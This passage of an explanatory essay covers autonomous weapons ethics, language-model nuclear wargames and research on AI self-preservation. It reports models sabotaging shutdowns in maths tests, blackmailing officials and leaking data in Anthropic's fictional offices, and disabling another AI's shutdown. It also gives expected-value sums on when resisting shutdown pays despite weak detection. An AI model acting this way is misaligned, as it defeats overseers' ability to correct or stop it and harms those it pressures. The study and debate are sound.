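| Had faced an ethical situation in which they didn't know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

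Most of these answers describe attitudes, and the mistreatment that troops admitted to could range from breaking a door to beating someone. The figures don't show how many troops unlawfully killed someone. People also tend to under-report their own offences, so the true rate of mistreatment was probably above 10%.

The result that best supports Arkin is that troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Suppose that half the troops were very angry, and that anger caused the whole difference. If the calm half offended at a rate of *r* and the angry half at 2*r*, the average was 1.5*r*, and calming everyone would have reduced it to *r*. That would be a large improvement, but two thirds of the mistreatment would remain. The true reduction may be smaller, because heavy fighting makes troops angry and may also lead to mistreatment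 in other ways.

Arkin also lists explanations that other writers have given for war crimes. They include revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders, poor training, pressure for a high body count, and the belief that killing civilians will help win the war. He writes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a robot could still kill civilians on the orders of a commander who thinks this way.

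### What a calm robot would lack

A robot that feels no anger also feels no compassion, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues can be an important check on the killing of civilians. Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), to the UN Human Rights Council, accepts much of Arkin's argument. Heyns agrees that robots "can shoot second" and would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear, and adds that they don't rape and wouldn't torture anyone unless someone programmed them to. But he worries that decisions over life and death may require compassion and intuition, which people might have and robots do not.

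Arkin himself quotes a figure on how often soldiers hold back. In US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, only 15% said they had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance to. Historians have since doubted that S. L. A. Marshall, who published the figure, gathered his data systematically.

If it is even roughly right, many soldiers spared people they could lawfully have killed, though some were presumably just taking cover. A robot wouldn't have this reluctance to kill, which prevents deaths but not war crimes, since enemy soldiers are legal targets.

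### Calm doesn't help a robot recognise a civilian

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, thinks talk about robots' emotions hides what they can't do (*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, 2012). He quotes Gordon Johnson, a former Pentagon official, who said robots "don't get hungry" and aren't afraid. Sharkey replies that the same is true of a landmine and his washing machine.

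The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians. Sharkey argues that a robot would need sensors that do more than detect a human shape, as well as common sense about what is happening around it. It would also need a definition of a civilian precise enough to program, and the law doesn't provide one. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey cites Israel's Harpy as a machine without such understanding. It circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, but it can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

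The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military gain. Software can help with part of this by choosing the bomb that does the least damage around a target. Sharkey imagines a school with 200 children near the target, where such software picks a bomb that kills 50 children instead of 200. He thinks only an accountable human commander should make the harder decision of whether to attack at all.

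Software now recognises objects in images far better than it did in 2012, and language models can discuss context in ways that Sharkey doubted machines would manage. These advances weaken his point about sensors, but they don't show that a machine can reliably judge a stranger's intentions through dust and smoke.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow describes problems that better cameras wouldn't solve. In many conflict zones, men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and children may climb on an old tank in a playground. A badly wounded, unconscious soldier is not a legal target, but he may look exactly like one lying in ambush.

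### Arkin's replies

The philosopher Sparrow describes two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. In the first, Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would keep a robot's attacks within the law. Sharkey objects that the governor has no sensors of its own and depends on other systems, which nobody had yet built, to identify civilians. Sparrow objects that ethics isn't a list of rules. He argues that whether a killing is murder depends on intention and legitimacy, and he doubts that a computer can assess such things without human-level general intelligence.

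Arkin also suggests that a person could monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene. Sparrow answers that this would remove much of the weapon's military advantage, which is that it can act faster than people and keep working when it can't contact them.

Others have proposed that the robot should refer a decision to a human only when its confidence is low. Sparrow thinks this fails too, because recognising a hard case takes as much judgement as deciding it. That overstates the difficulty, since a doctor can often see that a scan is unclear without knowing what it shows, and software can similarly report low confidence. The dangerous cases are those in which the software reports high confidence in a wrong answer. A robot that refers too many decisions could also overwhelm its supervisors, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

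In the second round, Sparrow finds Arkin's side stronger. A military could restrict its robots to places with few civilians, such as under the sea, or to targets that don't look civilian, such as tanks and military aircraft. Sparrow accepts that machines could be reliable in these cases, perhaps more so than people, though they would still struggle to recognise a crew that had surrendered or a ship too damaged to fight.

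This reply defends the use of robots but gives up much of Arkin's original case. The troops in the Iraq survey were fighting insurgents among civilians, where anger and fear do the most damage. A submarine crew encounters few civilians it could mistreat. Robots can therefore tell targets apart most easily in places where, for the most part, their lack of anger and fear would prevent the fewest crimes.

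Arkin also replies that critics should compare robots with real soldiers. Sparrow objects that a soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow holds that the standard for protecting civilians is perfection, even though people rarely meet it.

That is a good reason to punish the soldier, but it is less convincing as a rule for choosing weapons. If one weapon kills two civilians where another kills three, choosing the first saves a life. Heyns raises the possibility that states would have to use robots if robots complied with the law better than people, much as some human rights groups have called for more precise bombs. He expects the answer to depend on the setting. A robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard, but one that must distinguish a civilian holding a large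 piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

### The objection from respect

Sparrow thinks that something would be wrong with using robots even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war people must treat one another as persons. A soldier who asks whether someone is a civilian is asking whether that person has a right not to be attacked. When a robot selects the target, nobody asks this about the particular person it kills.

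Sparrow acknowledges a weak point in his argument. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing. That officer can respect the enemy as much as someone who fires a cruise missile, who also rarely knows who is at the target.

Sparrow therefore falls back on what killing by robot expresses. Mutilating a corpse doesn't make the dead person suffer, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt. He believes most people see killing by robot in a similar way, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it. Such attitudes can change, and he admits this makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons would like. It also isn't obvious that a panicking young soldier shows a civilian more respect.

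Sparrow still thinks the objection is strong enough to justify a treaty against the weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a UN review conference that ended in November 2026 agreed to continue work for two more years but did not start negotiating binding rules.

### Would governments fight more often?

Heyns explains how robots could make governments more willing to go to war, as Lin and colleagues feared. People don't want to die, to lose relatives or to kill, and these feelings restrain governments as well as individuals. Robots weaken all three restraints on the side that owns the robots. When none of that side's soldiers are killed, its voters may lose interest in the war, and the decision to fight then depends mainly on money and diplomacy.

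Heyns concludes that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. The break-even point is easy to calculate. If robots reduce the deaths in an average conflict by a fraction *r*, the total rises once the number of conflicts grows by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − *r*)

With a 30% reduction, 43% more conflicts would cancel the benefit. If robots halved the deaths, the number of conflicts would have to double.

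One objection is that this reasoning would also count against body armour, field hospitals and anything else that keeps soldiers alive. Heyns answers that removing all risk from one side is different from reducing it, because the result is closer to one-sided killing than to war. That may be a good moral distinction, but it doesn't explain why leaders would behave differently only when the risk reaches zero. More likely, each reduction in risk makes war slightly easier to choose, and some reductions are worth it. Lower risk to soldiers might also help a government that wants to stop a massacre abroad.

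Drones with human pilots offer some evidence about the effect of protecting soldiers without removing emotion, because the pilot is out of danger but a person still decides whether to kill. Sharkey notes that the United States used drones more and more in Iraq and Afghanistan. The CIA also used them for targeted killings outside the war zones, in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and the Philippines.

This is consistent with a lower threshold for using force but doesn't prove it, because without drones the United States might have sent piloted aircraft or relied on local armies. Sparrow cites Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow doesn't accept this as consent, since people had to choose between two dangers imposed by others, but their preference is still some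 evidence that the army's operations were worse.

Heyns suggests that if the public wouldn't support sending troops, the alternative to a drone strike may be no attack at all. So drones could have saved lives where they replaced an army, but led to deaths where there would otherwise have been no attack. A list of strikes can't show which happened more often.

Sparrow points out that the threshold problem applies to any weapon that keeps its user safe, not just autonomous ones. But autonomy could make it worse. Remotely piloted drones need satellite links and trained operators, which limit how many a country can fly. Autonomous weapons don't need a constant link or a pilot for each aircraft, so a government could use far more of them.

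### Fear and escalation

Fear can worsen a crisis by leading a leader who expects an attack to strike first, but it can also make leaders look for a way out because they are terrified of the consequences. Machines can also make it easier to back down. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

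Arkin's robot might help here too, because it would not panic when hit. But suppose both sides have robots ordered to fire only when fired upon, and one misfires. The other returns fire, and both can then keep firing without breaking their orders. Heyns warns that autonomous systems may become even less predictable when they interact, and that machines can decide too fast for a human supervisor to stop them.

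Leaders, unlike battlefield robots, have days to think. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine were open-ended.

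On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

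Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and that 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved making a concession or surrendering.

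The 95% figure may overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon. On a scale that ends at 1,000, Payne counts every action at level 450 or higher as nuclear use, which includes a threat of strategic attack, at 850. A game in which one side jumped straight to that threat could count even if nobody launched a weapon.

### Did the models escalate because they had no fear?

One explanation Payne offers is that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, while models reason about nuclear war without feeling its horror. His other explanation is that people may be less restrained than they seem. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and a worse crisis might have ended differently. He adds that the models learned from Cold War writing, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

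Lack of fear can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved so differently from each other. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. The same model was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, where the median of its highest action in each game was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games. It was no more afraid in the open-ended games than in those with a deadline. Payne suspects that its training to avoid harmful answers made it cautious until a deadline made defeat certain, but he can't check this without access to the training details.

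The models also gave very human reasons for their choices. In one game Claude, playing a declining power, argued that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked, and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign. A language model can pick up this concern with prestige from human writing, whether or not it feels anything. Arkin assumed that designers could simply leave emotions out, which is easier with a robot that follows programmed rules than with a language model.

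The models also did not reliably avoid the kind of mistake that Arkin called scenario fulfilment. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. Gemini predicted that it was bluffing again and would attack with conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record, and a person might have made the same mistake.

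The rules of the game gave the models a reason to escalate. Whichever side took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a side that gained enough territory won. The briefing for one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Since no real people could die, a player who wanted to win, human or model, had little reason to hold back.

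No human players took part, so the games can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive. But experts in an exercise aren't afraid of dying either, so fear of a real war can't explain the difference.

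A real president also has advisers, allies and generals who can object, and may have days to change course. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, though he expects them to play a growing part in assessing crises. A leader who consults a model will still be afraid and may want a way to back down, which the model may not suggest if it behaves as it did in these games.

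## Does a machine that never evolved have any reason to preserve itself?

Arkin's argument for armed robots began with the claim that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, and some researchers make a similar claim about machines in general. They argue that animals avoid death because evolution favoured the ones that did, and that machines didn't evolve this way, so they should have no reason to resist being switched off. Critics reply that a machine with an unfinished task does have a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task once it has stopped.

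Self-preservation here means behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged, whatever causes it and whether or not the system feels anything. A machine could block its off switch without having any feelings about its own survival, and a person trying to turn it off mainly needs to know whether the switch will work.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two were linked in primate history. Intelligence is the ability to pursue goals, but it doesn't supply them. Natural selection made survival a goal for animals. AI systems did not evolve, so for them "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and people can choose their goals.

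Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These examples separate intelligence from the wish to rule but not from the wish to survive, since an orangutan with no interest in ruling others will still flee from a tiger.

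The philosopher Maarten Boudry restated the case in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (Human Progress, March 2026). He points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though it can't win once it's off. Its goal covers only one game, or even one move, and ends when that does. Boudry thinks designers should give every AI system goals of this kind, which apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions.

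The chess program is a weak test, though. It can only make moves on a board, and it has no information about the plug, so it would behave the same way whether or not it had a reason to stay on. An AI agent that can read email and run commands may be able to find out about a planned shutdown and try to prevent it.

### A reason to stay on that doesn't come from evolution

The reply to Zador and LeCun predates their article. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) recounts that in 2008 Stephen Omohundro described self-protection as a drive in goal-directed systems, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called self-preservation a convergent instrumental value. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. "Convergent" means that systems with very different final goals would arrive at the same instrumental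 one. Hinton put the argument briefly in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

In a public debate on Facebook in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to LeCun and Zador a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can stop that person. Russell said that however small the chance of a shutdown, the best plan for getting the coffee includes stopping the person, and the robot needs no fear, hatred or love of power to follow that plan.

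Some simple arithmetic shows how this works, and adds a cost for resisting, which Russell's example leaves out. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to a machine, that there is a 0.3 chance people will switch it off first, and that preventing this costs 1. The machine can expect

- if it complies: (1 − 0.3) × 10 = 7
- if it resists: 10 − 1 = 9

Resisting comes out ahead, although nothing in the calculation gives any value to the machine's existence. More generally, let *V* be the value of finishing, *p* the chance of a shutdown and *c* the cost of resisting. Resisting pays whenever

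*pV* > *c*

The task itself doesn't appear in the formula, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expected the same behaviour from machines with very different jobs.

### What the sum takes for granted

The argument for self-preservation applies only to a machine that plans. The machine must represent in some way that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and it must choose actions by their consequences. The argument doesn't apply to a thermostat, which does neither.

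To resist, the machine also has to care about finishing and give little weight to obedience. In the example, resisting is better by 2, so the machine would comply if disobeying an order counted as a loss of more than 2. LeCun made a similar point when he told Russell that giving a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards would be stupid, much like building a car without brakes.

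Russell answered that companies deploy systems with bad objectives all the time, and cited Facebook's software for choosing what users see, which had once maximised clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. Engineers fix most products this way, but it works only when the product can't interfere with the repair, and Facebook's software had no way to stop its engineers from changing it.

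The machine must also lose little by resisting and have a good enough chance of success. If it would lose more than 3, complying is better. Zador similarly argued that attacking people is a poor strategy for a coffee robot, because people would retaliate. If resistance succeeds only with probability *q*, it yields 6 + 3*q*, which exceeds 7 only when *q* is above one third. A weak machine in a well-guarded building therefore has little reason to resist, but an upgrade might give it one, even if its goal stayed the same.

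The machine also has more reason to resist shutdown when the task is longer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shutdown each day, and the machine gets its reward of 10 only at the end. For a one-day job, the expected loss from complying is 0.1, far less than the 1 it would lose by resisting. After about ten days, the expected loss from complying passes 1, and resisting becomes the better choice. Over a 36-day job, the total chance of a shutdown is about 0.3, as in the example. The argument therefore applies more to agents that work for weeks than to a chatbot that answers one question.

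Boudry proposes a rule that any resistance sets the machine's reward to zero. If people always detect resistance, resisting yields −1 and the machine complies. But resisting is still the better choice for the machine whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. The rule also has to become part of what the machine pursues, and it may have little effect if goal misgeneralisation has given the machine a different goal from the written one.

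A designer could instead make a shutdown worth 10, the same as finishing. Complying would then have an expected value of 10, and resisting 9. But if a shutdown were worth more than finishing, the machine would have a reason to provoke one.

### Does it hold for almost any goal?

A single worked example can't show that most goals lead to self-preservation. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine how a machine would choose if its basic desires were selected at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires it already has. These biases make such choices more likely, but not inevitable.

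Alex Turner, who has also studied the question mathematically, finds the Facebook debate confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written as TurnTrout, he argues that the participants should have estimated how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given a particular environment and the goals a machine might plausibly have. This seems right, because Russell showed that a coffee robot can have a reason to disable the off switch and LeCun showed that a designer can remove that reason, but neither showed how often real designers will succeed.

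Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as the theory predicts. Someone sent for coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources so that nobody can interfere. This is a good objection to the extreme version of the argument, in which a machine pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. But a machine that weighed effort against benefit wouldn't conquer the world for a cup of coffee either, because the effort would be enormous and the benefit tiny. It would have reason to take small, easy precautions, as people do. For example, a person who has to finish a report will ask colleagues not to switch off the computer.

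The same essay quotes the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks self-preservation can't be a subgoal. In his view, a machine would care about its survival only if it had a body that it constantly had to maintain, as a living cell does. Today's language models don't sustain themselves through the text they write, so they may not care about survival the way an animal does. But a model might still block a shutdown to finish its work.

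### Could competition breed a survival instinct?

Selection among machines might produce an instinct for self-preservation even if nobody builds one in. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this selection has already begun. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more successors than others, and the successors inherit the traits responsible. AI models differ, companies build new models from the successful ones, and the unsuccessful ones disappear. Hendrycks expects competition to favour deceptive, power-seeking agents, because companies and governments will adopt whatever helps them beat their rivals.

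Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, because a dog that bites people is usually put down or kept from breeding. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, whereas breeders choose the traits they want. Developers, customers and regulators still decide which AI models get copied, so Boudry and Friederich call the models domesticated. They add that domestication doesn't make the models safe, because an army could deliberately select for lethal weapons.

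A small calculation shows how much the breeder matters. Suppose that models with a tendency to resist replacement leave 10% more successors than other models, and that developers notice and discard a fraction *d* of them in each generation. Their numbers relative to other models then change by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − *d*)

A tendency found in 1% of models spreads to half of them in about 48 generations if developers never notice it. If they catch 10% of the models that have it in each generation, its growth factor falls to 0.99 and it slowly dies out. Even imperfect oversight can therefore be enough to eliminate it, provided the advantage is small and the tendency is visible.

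Boudry and Friederich's comparison with other industries is weak because an AI's dangerous tendencies may be harder to see than an airline's failures. They argue that competition made flying safer because passengers choose airlines they trust, and they mention the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Unlike a plane crash, which is public, a tendency to resist shutdown may stay hidden until somebody tries to shut the system down.

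Boudry and Friederich argue that a machine would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it only if it were already selfish. This works as an objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary story. But a machine that isn't selfish could also hide a tendency to resist shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from finishing a task. Boudry and Friederich don't address this possibility, since they leave instrumental goals outside the scope of their paper.

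Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human control, and the copies varied, blind selection could take over, as it does when domestic animals go feral. Copies that avoided deletion would become more common simply because the others had been deleted. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language account of the work, Boudry (2025) says Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich came to worry less about evolution but still worries about other ways AI could go wrong.

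Darwin also described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best. Training could do something similar to AI models. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that learns to overcome obstacles may treat a shutdown as one of them. Resistance to shutdown could therefore arise without anyone intending it and without competition in the wild.

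### Interrupting a maths test

In experiments published in September 2025, the AI safety company Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems. A reader of Boudry's Human Progress essay cited these results against his claim that language models are indifferent to shutdown.

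After critics blamed unclear instructions, Palisade told the models that they must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this order took priority over all others. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but didn't end it, and Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Models were also less likely to obey when the order appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. Palisade favors the explanation that some models learn during training to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions.

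Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, varying the instructions and running 1,000 trials of each version.

| Instructions or timing | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
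| The same priority, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure covers only the trials in which Gemini complied immediately. DeepMind's researchers counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the other 93% weren't necessarily all sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its rates and DeepMind's aren't comparable.

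The clearer instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 trials of each version. DeepMind's researchers found that Palisade's stricter wording worked less well than their own, so the details of an order matter. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean many failures across millions of uses.

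Google has an interest in a harmless explanation, since one of the models is its own. But the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small, one-week attempt and concludes that mundane causes can sometimes explain apparent failures of this kind. It leaves open whether models would resist again if they were under more pressure to finish the task while the instructions stayed clear.

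### Blackmail in an invented office

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models from several developers in a more dramatic situation. It gave them harmless business goals at fictional companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Some models then read that an updated version would replace them, while others read that the company's plans had changed and now conflicted with their goal.

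Models from every developer turned against the company in at least some cases, for instance by blackmailing officials or leaking information to competitors. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time. Models often did such things despite direct orders not to. Some also misbehaved when they faced replacement but had no particular goal. This is hard to explain in purely instrumental terms, because there was no stated task for the replacement to interrupt.

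These rates come from stories that Anthropic designed to leave few other options. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an earlier version from Anthropic's report published with Claude 4. In that version, the model read emails that implied it would soon go offline and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry describes the setup as a series of arrows pointing to blackmail. Colleagues in the story mourned the AI as if it were a friend about to die. He thinks the model continued the story in the way its training on human writing made likely.

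The contrived setup makes the 96% figure useless for estimating what happens in real offices. Boudry accepts that the behaviour is still not harmless, and he thinks today's agents are too unpredictable to have free access to people's email and bank accounts. A blackmail message does the same damage to its victim whether the model was pursuing a goal or playing a part.

### How people retell the tests

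The Quanta Magazine essay, published in April 2026, criticizes popular accounts for leaving out what the researchers told the models. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned of its replacement and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, which instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and added that "nothing else matters". Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4.

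The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told a similar story about GPT-4, which hired a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off websites and claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had told the model to hire someone and had supplied an account, a credit card and a false name, but in Harari's version it thought of hiring someone by itself. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out these instructions. The essay suggests that frightening stories benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful.

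These corrections matter because a machine that resists shutdown after someone has told it that nothing else matters is following an extremely badly written order. But the maths tests don't support the essay's further conclusion that people have no reason to fear a machine that resists shutdown unless they tell it to. In DeepMind's version, the user simply asked Gemini to work through the problems, and it sometimes interfered with the shutdown even after an explicit order to allow it. The suggestion about marketing doesn't explain Palisade's results either, since Palisade doesn't sell the models it tests.

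In 2026, a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would protect another AI system from shutdown, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly dealings with the other system.

Fortune contrasts this with research by Google DeepMind, which found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of its goal. DeepMind added that businesses almost never use such language in real prompts. Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments on protecting other models, told Fortune that her prompts didn't use it either.

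### Orders, imitation or a goal

DeepMind's researchers attribute Gemini's behaviour in the maths tests to ambiguous orders. The user had asked for answers and, in some versions, for compliance with a shutdown, and it was unclear which request took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its work. In 89% of those cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A person in an escape room might likewise treat a warning to stop as part of the puzzle.

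A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post replied that this is what instrumental reasoning looks like. The model inferred that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task and acted on that inference. Clearer orders changed the result because the model weighted them above the task. On this view, an order can suppress one unwanted shortcut, but a more capable system will find others that nobody thought to forbid.

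One of the researchers answered that the critic was conflating a narrow and a general form of the behaviour. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because of the task it has just received, and a better instruction removes the resistance. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself that it would carry from one job to the next. The critic didn't find this reassuring, because a model that concluded anew in every job that staying on was useful would be about as dangerous as one that always sought to stay on.

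The two sides agree about most of what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether instructions will keep working. Giving models a task in a prompt and then changing the prompt can't settle that. Another commenter suggested using further training to instil a goal, then testing whether an order to allow shutdown could override it. If the model still complied, that would be good evidence for the researchers' view.

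Imitation fits other results better. Models are trained on human writing, which includes many stories in which threatened characters lie, bargain and protect their friends. Imitating these characters would help explain why some models resisted replacement without having a goal, and why Gemini 3 Flash protected a friendly system whose survival may not have helped Gemini with its own task. Imitation explains less about behaviour in a maths test, which doesn't resemble those stories, unless Gemini's suspicion that it was in a puzzle gave it a story to imitate.

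*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post, contrasts DeepMind's results with Anthropic's. The two are hard to reconcile if every model's behaviour had the same cause, but the causes may differ. Unclear instructions may explain most of the trouble in the maths test, and imitation may explain much of the blackmail.

### How an instinct would differ

A machine with a survival instinct would protect itself whatever it was doing. If survival were only an instrumental goal, the machine would protect itself only as far as that helped with its task, so its behaviour would differ in several situations.

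| Situation | With a survival instinct | With an instrumental goal | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied |
| Shutdown has clear priority, but will also wipe the model | Resists more strongly | Complies if obedience outweighs the task | The same three models always complied |
| Replacement when the model has no stated goal | Resists | Has no clear reason to resist | Some models resisted |
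| Shutdown of another system | Has no reason to interfere | Interferes only if the other system helps with its task | Gemini 3 Flash nearly always protected a friendly system |

The maths tests fit the instrumental account much better than the instinct account. LeCun had made the same prediction in the Facebook debate, when he said a robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. The replacement tests and the tests with a friendly system fit neither account well, which is another reason to suspect imitation.

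In a reply to readers of his Human Progress essay, Boudry offered the counterexample of an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up, and asked where its survival instinct was. The drone has none, but it would still have a reason to avoid gunfire until it reached the target and blew itself up.

Replacing a machine would better show whether it has a survival instinct or preserves itself only to achieve its goal, but the experiments described here don't cleanly test this. Suppose operators want to delete a machine and install a different one that will do the same job better. A machine with a survival instinct would resist, but one that cared only about the job should help with the installation. Now suppose the operators will leave the machine running but change its goal. A survival instinct gives it little reason to object, but a machine that cares about its present goal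 has a strong reason, because it would no longer pursue that goal after the change. Such an objection would fit the bias towards preserving desires that Gallow found.

People can remove an instrumental reason for a machine to resist shutdown by letting it finish its task first, or by giving it a task that ends soon. But some jobs, such as guarding a warehouse or maximising a company's profits, have no natural end, so shutting down a machine that does one of them would always leave its task unfinished.

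## What tells a machine without appetites that it has done enough?

A machine that maximises a company's profits has never made enough, because any profit could be larger. An animal, by contrast, reaches satiation, the point at which it has met a need and more of the same has no value to it. As it eats, nerves that sense the stomach stretching and hormones from the gut reduce its hunger, and it then turns to water, sleep or a mate.

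Some researchers fear that a machine without satiation would pursue a wrong goal to extremes, and they want designers to write a similar limit into its goals. Experiments suggest this is hard to do. Two language models did not keep to limits that their instructions and rewards made clear, and simpler learning programs relieved their simulated needs without doing the work those needs were meant to encourage.

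### Rising goals and homeostatic goals

Let *x* be the amount of something that a machine collects, and let *U* measure how well the result meets its goal. The simplest goal that only rises is

*U* = *x*

Homeostasis means keeping an internal quantity, such as temperature or stored energy, near a set value. A homeostatic goal with a set value of 10 could be

*U* = −(*x* − 10)²

This is highest at *x* = 10, where it equals zero, and falls on either side.

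| Amount so far | Value of one more unit if *U* = *x* | Value of one more unit if *U* = −(*x* − 10)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | +9 |
| 9 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 |
| 20 | +1 | −21 |

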